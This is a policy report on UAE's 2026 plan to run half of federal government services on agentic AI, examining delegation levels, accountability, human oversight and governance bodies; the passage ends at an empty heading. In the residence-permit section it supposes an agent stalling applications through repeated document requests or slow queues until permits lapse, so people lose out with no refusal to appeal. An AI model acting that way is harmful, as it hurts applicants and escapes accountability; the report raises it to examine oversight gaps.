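# Accountability and human oversight of AI agents in the UAE government

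## What the UAE announced, and what accountability means

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates in the Gulf. On 23 April 2026, its Cabinet announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that goes beyond answering questions and pursues a goal through a series of steps, using tools and other computer systems. An AI agent is one such system with a particular job, such as checking tax returns. A government delegates to an agent when it gives the agent a task and some power to decide or act in the government's name.

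Governments have automated decisions for decades, mostly with software that applies fixed rules to fixed data. A tax office's computer works out a late-filing penalty from the date of filing, and an official who knows the rule can explain why a taxpayer owes that sum. An AI agent chooses many of its own steps and may choose different ones in similar cases. If it gets a case wrong, it may be hard to find an official who made the decision, or one who can explain it. The UAE plan raises this problem across a whole government at once.

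### The announcement of 23 April 2026

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, chaired the Cabinet meeting. According to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he said the aim was to move 50% of government sectors and services "to Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making". The project also covers operations. Ministries are to redesign their policies, processes and procedures in phases around what AI can do, and the government expects this to lower costs, raise productivity and speed up services.

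The April text does not define how to count the half. Counting services would give a rarely used permit the same weight as a visa that hundreds of thousands of people apply for, while counting transactions would let a ministry reach the target with a few busy services. Officials at an August workshop also discussed a self-assessment mechanism with technical and operational criteria for what qualifies as agentic AI, according to Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*. If federal ministries and authorities grade their own systems, the final percentage will depend partly on how generously they do so.

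Sheikh Mohammed told the Cabinet that AI models can now "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". That is a claim about the technology, and he did not say that the government would let every agent work that way. In the same speech he described AI as an "executive partner to support decisions". His post on X that day, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026), was bolder. In it, he wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time" and that the executive partner is to "accelerate decisions". A person who makes a decision with AI support can later explain it, but there may be nobody who can do so if the AI decides.

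Later statements continued to describe AI both as supporting decisions and as making them. On 12 May Sheikh Mohammed spoke of AI that helps to "support decision making", but the same release, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, described the goal as models capable of "making decisions independently". In August officials working on strategy and policy adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026). AI systems are to "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks", according to *Agentic AI for Government Services* on the UAE Government's portal. The word "authorised" does not show whether an official approves each act separately or a whole class of acts in advance. By 25 November the Cabinet's target was a move to "models supported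 by Agentic AI", according to the English text in Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

Some of this variation probably comes from translation or the loose wording common in speeches. The November phrase does not show a retreat from autonomy, nor does the post on X grant legal power. How much an agent may decide depends on the powers its ministry gives it, and none of these statements specifies those powers.

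### What an agent does: renewing a passport

Passport renewal is a useful example because the government has named it among the first services for mira, an AI assistant it unveiled in November 2026. When applicants ask a conventional chatbot how to renew a passport, it gives them the fee, the list of documents and a link, and they complete the renewal themselves.

An agent starts from a goal. In most current designs, a language model receives an instruction like "renew this person's passport" and a list of tools it may use, such as a search of the identity register, a form-filling program and a payment system. The model picks an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next one, so nobody has to write out the steps beforehand. To renew a passport, it might look up the applicant's record, find that the photograph is too old, ask for a new one, complete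 the form, take the fee and submit the file.

Mohamed bin Taliah, an assistant minister of Cabinet affairs, described much of this when he presented mira. *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) reported that the assistant will work out what users need, draw on information that government entities already hold and prepare the documents. Preparing a file is clerical work, and an error in it is usually easy to fix, but issuing or refusing a passport changes what a person may lawfully do. An agent could handle every step up to that decision without any power to make it, and a small change to its permissions would then give it that power, perhaps without the applicant noticing.

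### Federal and emirate governments, and who runs the project

The 50% target applies only to the federal government. The 1971 constitution makes the federation responsible for certain subjects, including foreign affairs, defence, federal taxes, nationality, passports and residence, and leaves the rest to the emirates. Each of the seven emirates has its own ruler and a government that handles matters such as municipal services and land registration. The emirates also have their own AI plans. Abu Dhabi wants to be the first "fully AI-native government" by 2027 (Aletihad, *Abu Dhabi partners with global tech leaders*, 2025). Its Tamm app offers more than 1,200 services, compared with 380 on DubaiNow, Dubai's equivalent, according to figures published with Bin Bishr's *Mira is a milestone* (2026). Dubai has a separate agentic AI programme for 33 of its government entities (The National, *Dubai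 launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services*, 2026).

The two levels are easy to confuse, partly because the same people hold office in both. Sheikh Mohammed heads the federal government and rules Dubai, and Dubai's media office publishes many of the federal announcements. Some federal plans also cover local government. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, a federal body that Sheikh Mohammed approved in June, has the task of aligning digital projects "at the federal and local levels", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. A person with a complaint still has to know which government made the decision, because complaints about federal residence permits and Dubai parking fines go to different offices.

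Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the federal project. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the body that carries it out. The April announcement called this body a taskforce. On 10 June, Sharjah24's *UAE advances government AI transformation plan* (2026) called Al Gergawi chairman of the project's Executive Committee. Nine days later, Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) called him chairman of the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project. In late November, Saseendran still described him as chairman of both the taskforce and the Executive Committee. Within each ministry or authority, the minister or head leads a team for the project, under a framework described in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.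 In these announcements, "oversee" refers to whether and how quickly ministries adopt agents, not to checking what an agent decided in a person's case.

### Milestones to December 2026

The dates below are those of the event or, where the event's own date is unclear, of the first report.

- 23 April: The Cabinet announces the 50% target and the two-year deadline.
- 12 May: Al Gergawi briefs Sheikh Mohammed on the project's progress.
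- 18 May: The Cabinet adopts a framework of roles, a first list of services and training for 80,000 employees, Dubai Media Office reported.
- 20 May: The government launches its first four agents at a retreat, the subject of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*.
- 10 June: Fifty federal entities join a 90-day planning exercise, according to Sharjah24.
- 14 June: Sheikh Mohammed approves the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority.
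- 19 June: The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court set themselves targets of 75%, Sharjah24 reported.
- 9 August: The National Committee opens the project's work on strategy and policy.
- August: The National Committee issues a guide to designing government services with agentic AI.
- September: A ministerial council under Sheikh Mansour moves the project into its implementation phase, according to Middle East AI News.
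- October: Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, describes an "agent control tower" for following agents' decisions.
- 23 November: The government unveils mira.
- 25 November: The Cabinet approves an agentic AI strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for building and running agents, Gulf News reported.
- 27 November: The first 17 technology partners join FedAI, as Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reported.

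Mira is due to launch with a first group of services in March 2027 and cover all UAE government services by the end of that year. The two-year period ends in April 2028.

Unusually, the target and the deadline came first, the four agents followed within a month, and the Cabinet approved its strategy only in November, seven months into the 24-month period. The first agents also came before the design guide, so the guide cannot have shaped them from the start. A government can still learn by trying things out, and the official plan provides for pilots and continuous assessment.

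Most of these entries are also announcements, which are weaker evidence than a published rule or a working system. Later coverage can obscure that difference. In the official account of the 90-day exercise carried by Sharjah24, each entity was to choose one service or operation and take it through exploration, design and implementation planning. Middle East AI News later described the same exercise as a sprint "to develop AI agents", although the official account committed entities only to having a plan after 90 days, not an agent in use.

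### Accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" often means little more than responsible or well run.

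If an official refuses to renew a passport and the applicant goes to court, the official, or the authority behind the official, is the actor and the court is the forum. The authority has to give its reasons, the judge can question them, and the judgment may cancel the refusal. Accountability requires all three parts. An authority that publishes a statement nobody can question has informed the public but is not accountable to it. An inspector who can ask questions but whose findings have no consequences provides little more accountability, though Bovens counts informal consequences such as bad publicity.

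An AI agent is poorly suited to be the actor in an accountability relationship. It can give reasons for a refusal, even good ones, but these may not match the process that led to it. The agent also owes no duty to a court, and a fine or a dismissal would not punish it. The actor therefore has to be a person or an organisation, and there may be several candidates: the official who set the agent's permissions, the supervisor on duty, the head of the authority, or the company that supplied the model. Bovens discusses a version of this difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems to have made it. Building agents on a shared platform with 17 outside partners increases the number of contributors.

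It also matters who the forum is. Under the April announcement, the government will assess ministers on how fast they adopt the new system. This makes ministers accountable to their superiors for the pace of the rollout, but the person whose passport was refused needs a forum that will look at the refusal.

### Humans in the loop and on the loop

Discussions of AI oversight usually distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve an action before the agent carries it out, and a human on the loop, who watches the agent act on its own and can step in. In the passport example, an officer in the loop would open each finished file and press a button before the renewal went through. An officer on the loop would watch renewals go through on a screen and could stop the agent if something looked wrong.

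If an office handles 1,000 renewals a day and an officer spends two minutes approving each one, approval alone takes more than 33 hours of work a day, or about four full-time staff. Waiting for approval would cancel much of the speed the government wants from agents. An office could cut the two minutes to ten seconds, but it is doubtful that the officer would then be deciding anything. Watching from outside the loop takes less staff time and lets the agent work at its own pace, but a wrong refusal may reach the applicant before anyone notices it. Offices can combine the two, for instance by letting an agent grant straightforward renewals alone and sending every proposed refusal to an officer.

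Under these definitions, the official phrases imply different levels of human oversight. AI that supports decisions implies a person in the loop, or at least a person who makes the decision. A series of actions "without human intervention" allows at most a person on the loop, and would also describe an agent that nobody watches. Neither arrangement amounts to accountability in Bovens's sense. An officer who approves a refusal has exercised control over it, but becomes accountable only if someone can later demand the reasons and act on the answer.

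For any decision that the government delegates to an agent, then, there are five things to find out:

1. Who approved it, either case by case or by giving the agent a general permission?
2. Who watched the agent while it worked, and could that person have stopped it?
3. Who can correct the decision if it is wrong?
4. Who hears an appeal from the person affected?
5. Who answers for the harm if the correction comes too late?

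## Which decisions are handed to agents

An official who uses an AI agent can keep all of a decision, part of it or none. Suppose a ministry needs 200 office chairs and has received three bids. Its agent could do one of four things:

- Inform. The agent sets out the prices, delivery dates and warranties, and an official compares them and picks a supplier.
- Recommend. The agent ranks the bids and gives reasons. The official makes the choice and is free to make a different one.
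- Decide subject to approval. The agent picks a supplier and draws up the order, which goes out only when an official approves it.
- Decide and execute. The agent picks a supplier and sends the order. An official may be watching, or may learn of it later from the accounts.

One way to tell these degrees of delegation apart is to ask what would happen if the official were away. If the agent only informs or recommends, nobody would choose a supplier. If it needs approval, it would prepare the order, which would then wait for the official. If it decides and executes, it would order the chairs and they would be delivered without the official's involvement.

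In practice, an agent's recommendation can be almost the same as a decision that awaits approval, since an official who adopts every ranking contributes no more than one who signs every order. Still, an official who has to write the decision probably has some reasons for it, which a losing bidder may want to hear.

A single agent can also work at several degrees of autonomy. The agent that ranks suppliers might be free to send reminders, ask for missing documents and reject late bids, and rejecting a bid ends that company's chances. The scale therefore has to be applied to each decision separately, rather than to the agent as a whole.

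### The federal agents and their official descriptions

The government launched its first four agents on 20 May 2026, and Dubai Media Office described each in about a sentence. It says the procurement agent "supports procurement teams" and streamlines the search for suppliers. This fits an agent that informs or recommends, though streamlining could also include the power to drop incomplete bids. The tax auditing agent is meant to improve data verification and tax review. It informs if it shows an auditor where a company's tax return differs from its other records, and recommends if it marks the returns that deserve an audit.

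The customer happiness agent ("customer happiness" is the UAE government's usual term for customer service) gives human service staff quick access to information, so its role is to inform. The technical support agent is harder to classify because it "manages IT services" as well as assisting technical teams. "Manages" suggests that it can act, perhaps by resetting a password or restarting a server. Most such decisions affect only civil servants, but a wrong one could take a public service offline.

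The Ministry of Finance has published some results for a similar system, which uses generative AI in its call centre. In the first half of 2026, staff there resolved 97.11% of enquiries at first contact and answered calls in eight seconds on average, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (2026). These figures are better evidence of a working system than a launch is, but they measure speed and convenience, not how often the answers were correct.

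On the day of the May launch, Al Gergawi said that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was already running around 140 "Agentic AI assistants" on a platform called GovAI. He compared agentic AI to an extra colleague who carries out tasks "exactly the way you want them done", as reported in Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). This suggests that an employee chooses the task and the assistant does it, but the task could be anything from summarising a memo to paying an invoice. Without a list of tasks, we can't tell where the 140 assistants fall in that range. Officials were probably counting different sorts of system, since the government presented the four agents as the country's first cohort when one ministry already had 140 assistants.

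On 2 September, the Cabinet approved an AI adviser for its own use. It consists of 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects and make recommendations, according to Al Amir in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. The assistants also follow up on whether ministries carry out decisions. Ministers still make the decisions here, at least formally. But the project's strategy track aims to make complex decisions ten times faster, Aletihad reported, which would leave ministers less time to find flaws in the recommendations.

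The largest group of agents, those from the 90-day sprints that 50 federal entities began in June, is also the one with the least public information. The Dubai daily Al Bayan's Arabic report, *حكومة الإمارات تعقد ورشة عمل حول تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026), described a more ambitious goal than Sharjah24's version did. Each entity was to launch its chosen service or operation within the 90 days, although the last of the three stages was only to prepare an implementation plan. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* also described support to ensure that the selected services launched on time. The 90 days ended in early September. Searches of public sources found neither a list of the chosen services nor a count of those that had launched.

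The table also includes mira, the assistant for public services that the government unveiled in November.

| System | Status in early December 2026 | Official description | Degree it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Launched in May | Supports procurement teams, streamlines sourcing | Informs or recommends |
| Tax auditing agent | Launched in May | Improves data verification and tax review | Informs or recommends |
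| Customer happiness agent | Launched in May | Gives service staff quick access to information | Informs |
| Technical support agent | Launched in May | Manages IT services, assists technical teams | May decide and execute, on internal matters |
| About 140 GovAI assistants | In use, according to Al Gergawi | Agentic AI assistants at one ministry | Unknown |
| Cabinet AI Adviser | Approved in September | Analyses policy and law, gives recommendations | Recommends |
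| Services from the 90-day sprints | Unknown | One service or operation per entity | Unknown |
| Mira | Due in March 2027 | Works out what users need, prepares documents | Informs, and executes clerical steps |

### Whether "supports" means less autonomy

The April announcement promised autonomous execution and decision-making, but these descriptions of the four May agents are more modest, and none includes the word "decide". Three of the agents work for a named group of staff: they support procurement teams, "empower" service employees or assist technicians.

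The speeches at the same event were much bolder. Dubai Media Office reported that Al Olama spoke of systems capable of "independent thinking, planning, and execution". The National's story on the launch described AI agents as models that make decisions with limited supervision. Later descriptions of the project kept some of this language. In October the government opened a laboratory for testing agentic services, where ministries can redesign services around systems that analyse data, take actions and carry out tasks, according to Al Bayan's *حكومة الإمارات تطلق مختبر تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد في الخدمات الحكومية* (2026).

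The verbs "supports" and "empowers" also describe a benefit to staff without specifying which decisions the agent can make. An agent could be said to support a procurement team even if it approved every purchase below 10,000 dirhams (about $2,700) without asking anyone.

Going by their descriptions, the first agents have less autonomy than the April plan envisaged. This doesn't mean the government has lowered its aim, since the April target is for 2028 and agents with narrow powers are a sensible place to start. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs' plan, for instance, moves from assessment through training and pilots to full rollout, according to TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. A list of what each agent may do without approval would show how much autonomy it has, but no public list had been found for any of the four by early December.

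### The Arabic terms

The project's Arabic name suggests a more modest technology than the English one. Officials say "agentic AI" in English, but the Arabic term is الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد, literally "assistant AI" or "helping AI". Al Bayan printed the two terms side by side in June, so they are evidently meant as equivalents. An assistant normally helps someone else who makes the decisions, while "agentic" suggests a system that acts on its own.

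Some English-language coverage follows the Arabic wording. Emirates247's *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) described the systems launched in May as "AI assistants" that would support procurement, taxation, "dealer happiness" and technical services. "Dealer" looks like an over-literal translation of the Arabic word for a customer. The article gives a milder impression of the same four systems than the official English text does.

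The word المساعد ("assistant") does not necessarily mean that the AI has little authority. Mohamed bin Taliah, who leads the project's services track, said in August that real assistant AI plans how to complete a request, carries out the steps itself, coordinates between government bodies and handles exceptional cases, according to Al Bayan's report on the National Committee's design guide, *"الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد" تطلق دليلاً موحداً لتصميم خدمات حكومية* (2026). The same Arabic word is part of his job title, assistant minister, a post that can carry considerable authority.

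Some Arabic descriptions are as bold as any in English. In September, Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعيد رسم ملامح العمل الحكومي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) described the target as a move to assistant AI models that are ذاتية التنفيذ والقيادة, or "self-executing and self-directing". The Arabic term for "self-directing" is also the ordinary one for "self-driving" cars. Taken literally, the phrase leaves little room for an official to approve each step, but the article also listed supporting decision-making as one of the systems' functions.

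A third term appeared in October, when Al Olama said the UAE aimed to provide half of federal services through وكلاء, the plural of *wakil* (Khalil 2026, *عمر العلماء*). A *wakil* is an agent in the old sense, a person whom someone else has authorised to act for them. This is the closest of the three terms to delegation, and it raises the question of whom the agent acts for. Under the August design guide, the assistant completes a request on the customer's behalf. A system that judges applications for a ministry has a different job, and must sometimes refuse what the customer's assistant has requested. If one system did both jobs, applicants would find it hard to know whom it was acting for.

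### What 50% could count

What the target covers has changed as often as the description of the technology, but none of the versions here counts decisions. In April the target covered sectors, services and operations. In June TradeArabia gave it as half of "operations, procedures and services", and in August the Indian news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) listed "operations, services, and tasks". Al Olama's October figure was for services alone. Aletihad reported that in May Al Gergawi gave separate targets, half of institutional operations for one team and half of services for another. Separate targets are stricter because a ministry could not make up for untouched visa services by automating its payroll.

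The choice of unit matters a great deal. A hypothetical authority has ten services and handles a million transactions a year. One service prints 600,000 copies of certificates, each of which takes three steps and no judgement. The other nine issue permits and receive 400,000 applications in total. Each application takes twelve steps, the last of which is the decision to grant or refuse the permit. Over the year, the authority carries out 6.6 million steps, or tasks, and makes 400,000 decisions.

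The authority considers three plans. In plan A, agents print all the certificates. In plan B, agents handle every step for six rare permits, including the decision. Each of these permits has 2,000 applications. In plan C, agents do eight of the twelve steps on every permit application, and an officer decides.

| Share that involves agents | Services | Tasks | Transactions | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
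| Plan A: print certificates | 10% | 27% | 60% | 0% |
| Plan B: handle six rare permits | 60% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Plan C: prepare all permit files | 90% | 48% | 40% | 0% |

Plan A passes the 50% mark if the authority counts transactions. Plan B passes if it counts services, and so does plan C if services that agents only partly handle are included. Only plan B lets agents refuse someone a permit, and it gives them the smallest share of tasks and transactions. A government could therefore announce that it had reached 50% without handing agents any decisions where they could refuse a permit, or hand over thousands of such decisions and still be far from the target.

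Federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions through 1,633 digital services in a year, according to Al Amir. Half would be about 817 services or 154 million transactions. A few services are probably very busy, so handing half the services to agents could be very different from handing over half the transactions. Al Bayan reported that the officials who met in June to choose where to start discussed criteria including yearly transactions, numbers of users, clear procedures and up-to-date data. Those criteria favour busy, routine services, so the share of transactions handled by agents would rise faster than the share of services.

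### Dubai's programmes

Dubai has described its agents mainly by how much work they save. In November Sheikh Hamdan, the emirate's crown prince, approved 93 AI agents that are to free up 812,000 working hours, or about 8,700 per agent, and save 151 million dirhams, according to Saseendran in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*. Hours saved are a reasonable measure of efficiency but a poor measure of delegated power, since typing up a thousand inspection reports takes weeks, while deciding to close a restaurant because of one of them may take a minute.

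The City AI Agent is a smart-city system for understanding what residents need. If it works out that a district needs another bus route, it is informing or recommending, but it would be deciding and executing if it could also change the timetable. Dubai's accelerator programme, which began in October, is at an earlier stage. The Dubai Future Foundation, a government body, will use it to assess hundreds of candidate cases across 33 government entities, The National reported, though that number doesn't indicate how many will become working agents.

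Digital Dubai, the authority for the emirate's digital services, has also published a white paper with a matrix for classifying Dubai's AI systems, described in Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*. The matrix sorts systems by technology and, judging from the categories listed in HiDubai Focus' *Digital Dubai Launches AI Framework to Unify Government Adoption Across the Emirate*, by whether they work inside government or serve the public. The technology is either an autonomous agent or a retrieval system, which finds relevant documents and writes an answer from them. Digital Dubai had already used the matrix for more than 100 of its own systems, according to Middle East AI News' *Digital Dubai introduces AI Integration Matrix for AI adoption*.

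The matrix usefully separates systems that mostly inform from systems that can act, but it makes few finer distinctions. An agent that tells people the status of their application and an agent that rejects the application would fall in the same box because both are public-facing agents.

### The federal task classification

A federal classification might fill that gap. ANI and Middle East AI News reported that officials outlined "task classification frameworks" at the August workshop on strategy and policy. Neither report named any categories, and searches up to early December 2026 found no published version.

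The workshop dealt with work such as strategy, foresight and government performance, so the frameworks may have little to do with decisions about individuals and may not cover visas or licences at all. They could also sort tasks by urgency or department, without addressing how much an agent may do. The closest published criteria are the June ones for choosing services. As reported, those covered volume, complexity, readiness, cost and satisfaction, but not how badly a mistake could hurt someone or whether officials could undo it.

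### Three decisions on the scale

Those two questions matter a lot when an agent renews a trade licence, chooses a company for a tax audit or refuses a residence permit.

Licence renewal is the easiest decision to delegate. The conditions are usually plain, such as a valid lease and a paid fee, and an agent that decides and executes could renew most shopkeepers' licences in minutes. In July Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, completed what it called the country's first trade licence renewal using agentic AI, according to Aletihad's *Ajman becomes first government in UAE to launch headless government services* (2026). ("Headless" is a software term for a service without its own screens.) An employee may still have approved the renewal at the last step, so the completed transaction does not prove that the agent decided. If an agent renews a licence by mistake, the authority can usually withdraw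 it. A wrongful refusal may close the shop until it is corrected, so the arrangement suggested earlier for passports, in which an officer sees every proposed refusal, would suit licences too.

An agent that ranks companies for audit could in practice decide which ones are audited, although this use looks safer because an audit is not a penalty and an auditor carries it out. The Federal Tax Authority already uses AI to automate refunds of value added tax, according to Nukta's *UAE Federal Tax Authority expands AI services to automate refunds, simplify compliance*. The tax auditing agent could plausibly help to pick targets too, though its description does not mention this. Suppose that it scored 100,000 companies and the authority had enough auditors for 500. The auditors would formally decide, but nobody would look at the other 99,500 files, so the ranking would in practice determine who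 was audited. If the scores were unfair to small importers, auditors might not notice, because they would see only companies that seemed to have something to explain. A company can file an objection to the tax bill that follows, but it may never learn about the score.

Residence permits carry the highest stakes of the three, since a foreign worker who loses one can lose a job and the right to stay in the country. No public document found for this report gives an agent the power to refuse them. In July the ministerial council under Sheikh Mansour discussed changes to the law on residence and visas at the same meeting as the agentic AI project, according to Al Bayan's *برئاسة منصور بن زايد.. استعراض خطط التحول إلى أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026). The article does not connect the two, so the amendments are weak evidence of a plan to automate refusals.

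An agent could do harm here even without the power to refuse an application. The August design guide calls for the customer's consent before any action, which works well for a renewal, but no applicant consents to a refusal. An agent that only prepared files could still keep requesting documents, or put an application in a slow queue, until the old permit expired. The applicant would then be in much the same position as someone an officer had refused, but would have no refusal to cite.

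## The rules and bodies announced to govern the agents

Since April 2026 the UAE government has announced committees, policies, a guide, a strategy and a software platform for its AI agents. Only some of these could contain a rule that a ministry might break, for example by leaving an applicant in a slow queue.

Suppose the government wanted an officer to read the file before an agent refused anyone a residence permit. It could set up a committee to oversee this (a body), or pass a resolution that made a refusal invalid unless an officer had read the file first (a binding rule). It could advise ministries to have officers read the files (guidance), or aim for officers to read 95% of them by 2028 (a target). It could also build software that held back each refusal until an officer had opened the file (a technical tool).

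Only the resolution would give the applicant something to rely on in court. The software might protect more people, because it would work on every file even if nobody complained, but its operators could change a setting without telling the public.

The legal force of Cabinet policies is less clear. Ministries answer to the Cabinet, so a minister has good reason to follow its policies, but whether a person outside government can rely on one depends on its legal form and wording. In May, Sheikh Mohammed said the Cabinet had defined "the governance framework", but he was referring to the roles and responsibilities of ministries in carrying out the project, Dubai Media Office reported.

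### The committees and the five tracks

Sheikh Mansour chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which is below the Cabinet. In September the council reviewed the project's strategy, the projects that ministries had submitted for launch, and the results of a first phase in which the government surveyed its services, operations and tasks, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). In October it discussed the results of connecting ministries to FedAI, the shared platform for agents, Al Bayan reported. The Cabinet approved the platform six weeks later.

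The National Committee under Al Gergawi is responsible for execution. The work has five tracks, whose leaders and tasks Aletihad set out in May.

| Track | Leader | What the track is to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and training | Ohood Al Roumi, minister of state for government development and the future | 80,000 employees trained as agentic AI experts |
| AI technologies and data | Omar Al Olama, AI minister | Procedures for adopting AI assistants, approved guidelines and systems, secure infrastructure |
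| Operations and institutional support | Maryam Al Hammadi, minister of state and secretary general of the Cabinet | Half of institutional operations on agentic AI, through teams for human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit |
| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi, deputy minister of Cabinet affairs for strategic affairs | Complex decisions ten times faster, with accuracy and quality 100% better |
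| Government services | Mohamed bin Taliah, assistant minister of Cabinet affairs | Half of government services on agentic AI |

Most of these tasks are about getting agents into use. The main exception is Al Olama's track, which must provide ministries with a set of procedures and approved guidelines. Searches found no public version of the procedures.

The operations track includes internal audit. Internal auditors check whether a ministry follows its own rules, so they are an obvious choice to check its agents. But if agents take over much of the audit work, some agents will check other agents unless the ministry reserves that job for people.

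The training track aims to give its 80,000 employees the productive capacity of 800,000, so each would account for the work of ten. This target also affects oversight, because an employee in that position may have little time to look closely at any one case.

The strategy track is mainly about how the government plans and manages itself, although it has "governance" in its name. According to Middle East AI News, its seven pillars cover strategy and the projects that follow from it, foresight and intelligence, policymaking, the organisation and governance of government bodies, their performance, the country's competitiveness, and new ways of working.

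The track's principle, "human leads, AI enables", rules out very little. A minister who approved a policy of letting agents refuse permits could claim to follow it, even if no human saw any of the refusals. To work as a rule, the principle would have to specify who leads, at which step, and what happens to a decision made without that person.

The same track's target of making decisions 100% more accurate is hard to interpret because, taken literally, it can be met only if no more than half of decisions are accurate today. The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November instead aims for a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of government outputs, according to Gokulan. This might mean removing nine errors in ten, so a department that gets 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong would have to cut that to five. Measuring this would require an initial count of wrong decisions, and searches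 found no public baseline.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority

None of the tracks is responsible for checking ministries from outside, though the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority comes closest. It reports directly to the Cabinet, and its mandate includes setting standards for AI and "ensuring compliance across federal entities", according to Dubai Media Office. The official account does not specify whether the Authority may inspect an agent, order a ministry to switch one off or penalise a ministry that refuses.

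The Authority also leads the national AI strategy and oversees the design of digital services. Its chairman, Al Olama, runs the technology track, so he would be responsible for compliance in a project that he is helping to deliver. This has an advantage, since the people who build the systems know where they are likely to fail, but it would also give him a reason to be lenient if the project ran late.

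The UAE Data Office, one of the three bodies that the Authority absorbed, is a discouraging precedent. The government had announced it years earlier, but it never became fully operational, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The firm adds that by June 2026 the government had not issued the regulations needed to implement the 2021 data protection law. Businesses expect the Authority to finish them. The regulations would still do little for someone with a complaint about a ministry's agent, because the law exempts government data and the government authorities that process personal data.

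The Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, two financial zones with their own laws, each have a data protection commissioner who issues decisions and imposes sanctions, as Morgan Lewis points out. Each commissioner has power only within their own zone.

The Cabinet, the council, the committee and the Authority all belong to the executive. The Federal National Council, the country's consultative assembly, is outside the executive and can send the government recommendations. Al Bayan reported that Sheikh Mansour's council considered the assembly's views on the Arabic language and the birth rate at the same October meeting where it discussed FedAI. The assembly could send recommendations about agents in the same way.

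### The April policies

On the day it announced the 50% target, the Cabinet approved four texts on government services, which Dubai Media Office summarised. Agents will have to work within these texts, though none is specifically about agents.

The UAE Code for Government Services and Zero Bureaucracy replaces each ministry's own approach with common standards for service quality and simpler procedures. Simpler procedures mostly benefit applicants, but a ministry under pressure to remove steps may drop the requirement for a second signature on a refusal, because it can look like bureaucracy.

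The digital records policy makes digital records the official source of core data. The data sharing policy lets government bodies collect a piece of information once and then share it, including with the emirates' governments and private companies, under rules on privacy and security. Together, the policies affect which data an agent uses. When a person hands in a copy of a birth certificate with every application, an officer can notice that the digital record has the wrong year of birth. Once ministries stop asking for the copy, every agent that reads the record will use the wrong year, and the applicant may never see the error.

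The last of the four is a guide for aligning digital projects with national priorities. It emphasises feasibility studies, pilots and the reuse of shared components such as digital identity. These would be sensible precautions for agents too, but they take time, and the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they work.

Searches found no public text of any of the four, so it is impossible to tell which provisions are binding or whether a ministry that shares the wrong data faces any penalty.

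### The August 2026 design guide

Of the documents about agents that the government announced in 2026, searches found a public text only for the guide to designing services with agentic AI. The National Committee launched the guide at a workshop for service and AI teams from ministries and other federal entities. The UAE Government's portal links to the text, which is in Arabic only.

The principles, as Al Bayan reports them, follow a request from start to finish. Customers should be able to say easily what they need, and the assistant should understand what they mean before it starts. It should use information the government already holds instead of asking for it again, explain the steps, carry them out through government systems and keep the customer informed until the request is complete. Other provisions cover privacy, payment, consent, handover to an employee, corrections and objections.

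Bin Taliah told the workshop that the work of completing a service should move from the customer to the government. He said success depends on whether customers get the result they want, not on how many messages they exchange with the assistant. This makes more sense for a passport renewal, where the ministry and the customer usually want the same thing, than for a tax audit, which the company has not asked for and would prefer not to have. The guide seems to cover only services that people request, which would leave out the procurement and tax auditing agents launched in May.

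The guide is probably not binding. The portal calls it a "practical guide", and neither the portal nor Al Bayan mentions a penalty for ignoring it. Ministries may still follow it closely because the committee that wrote it also runs the project in which their ministers want to do well. An applicant could cite the guide in a complaint if an assistant skipped one of the steps, but would probably need another rule to have the decision cancelled.

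### Earlier guidance

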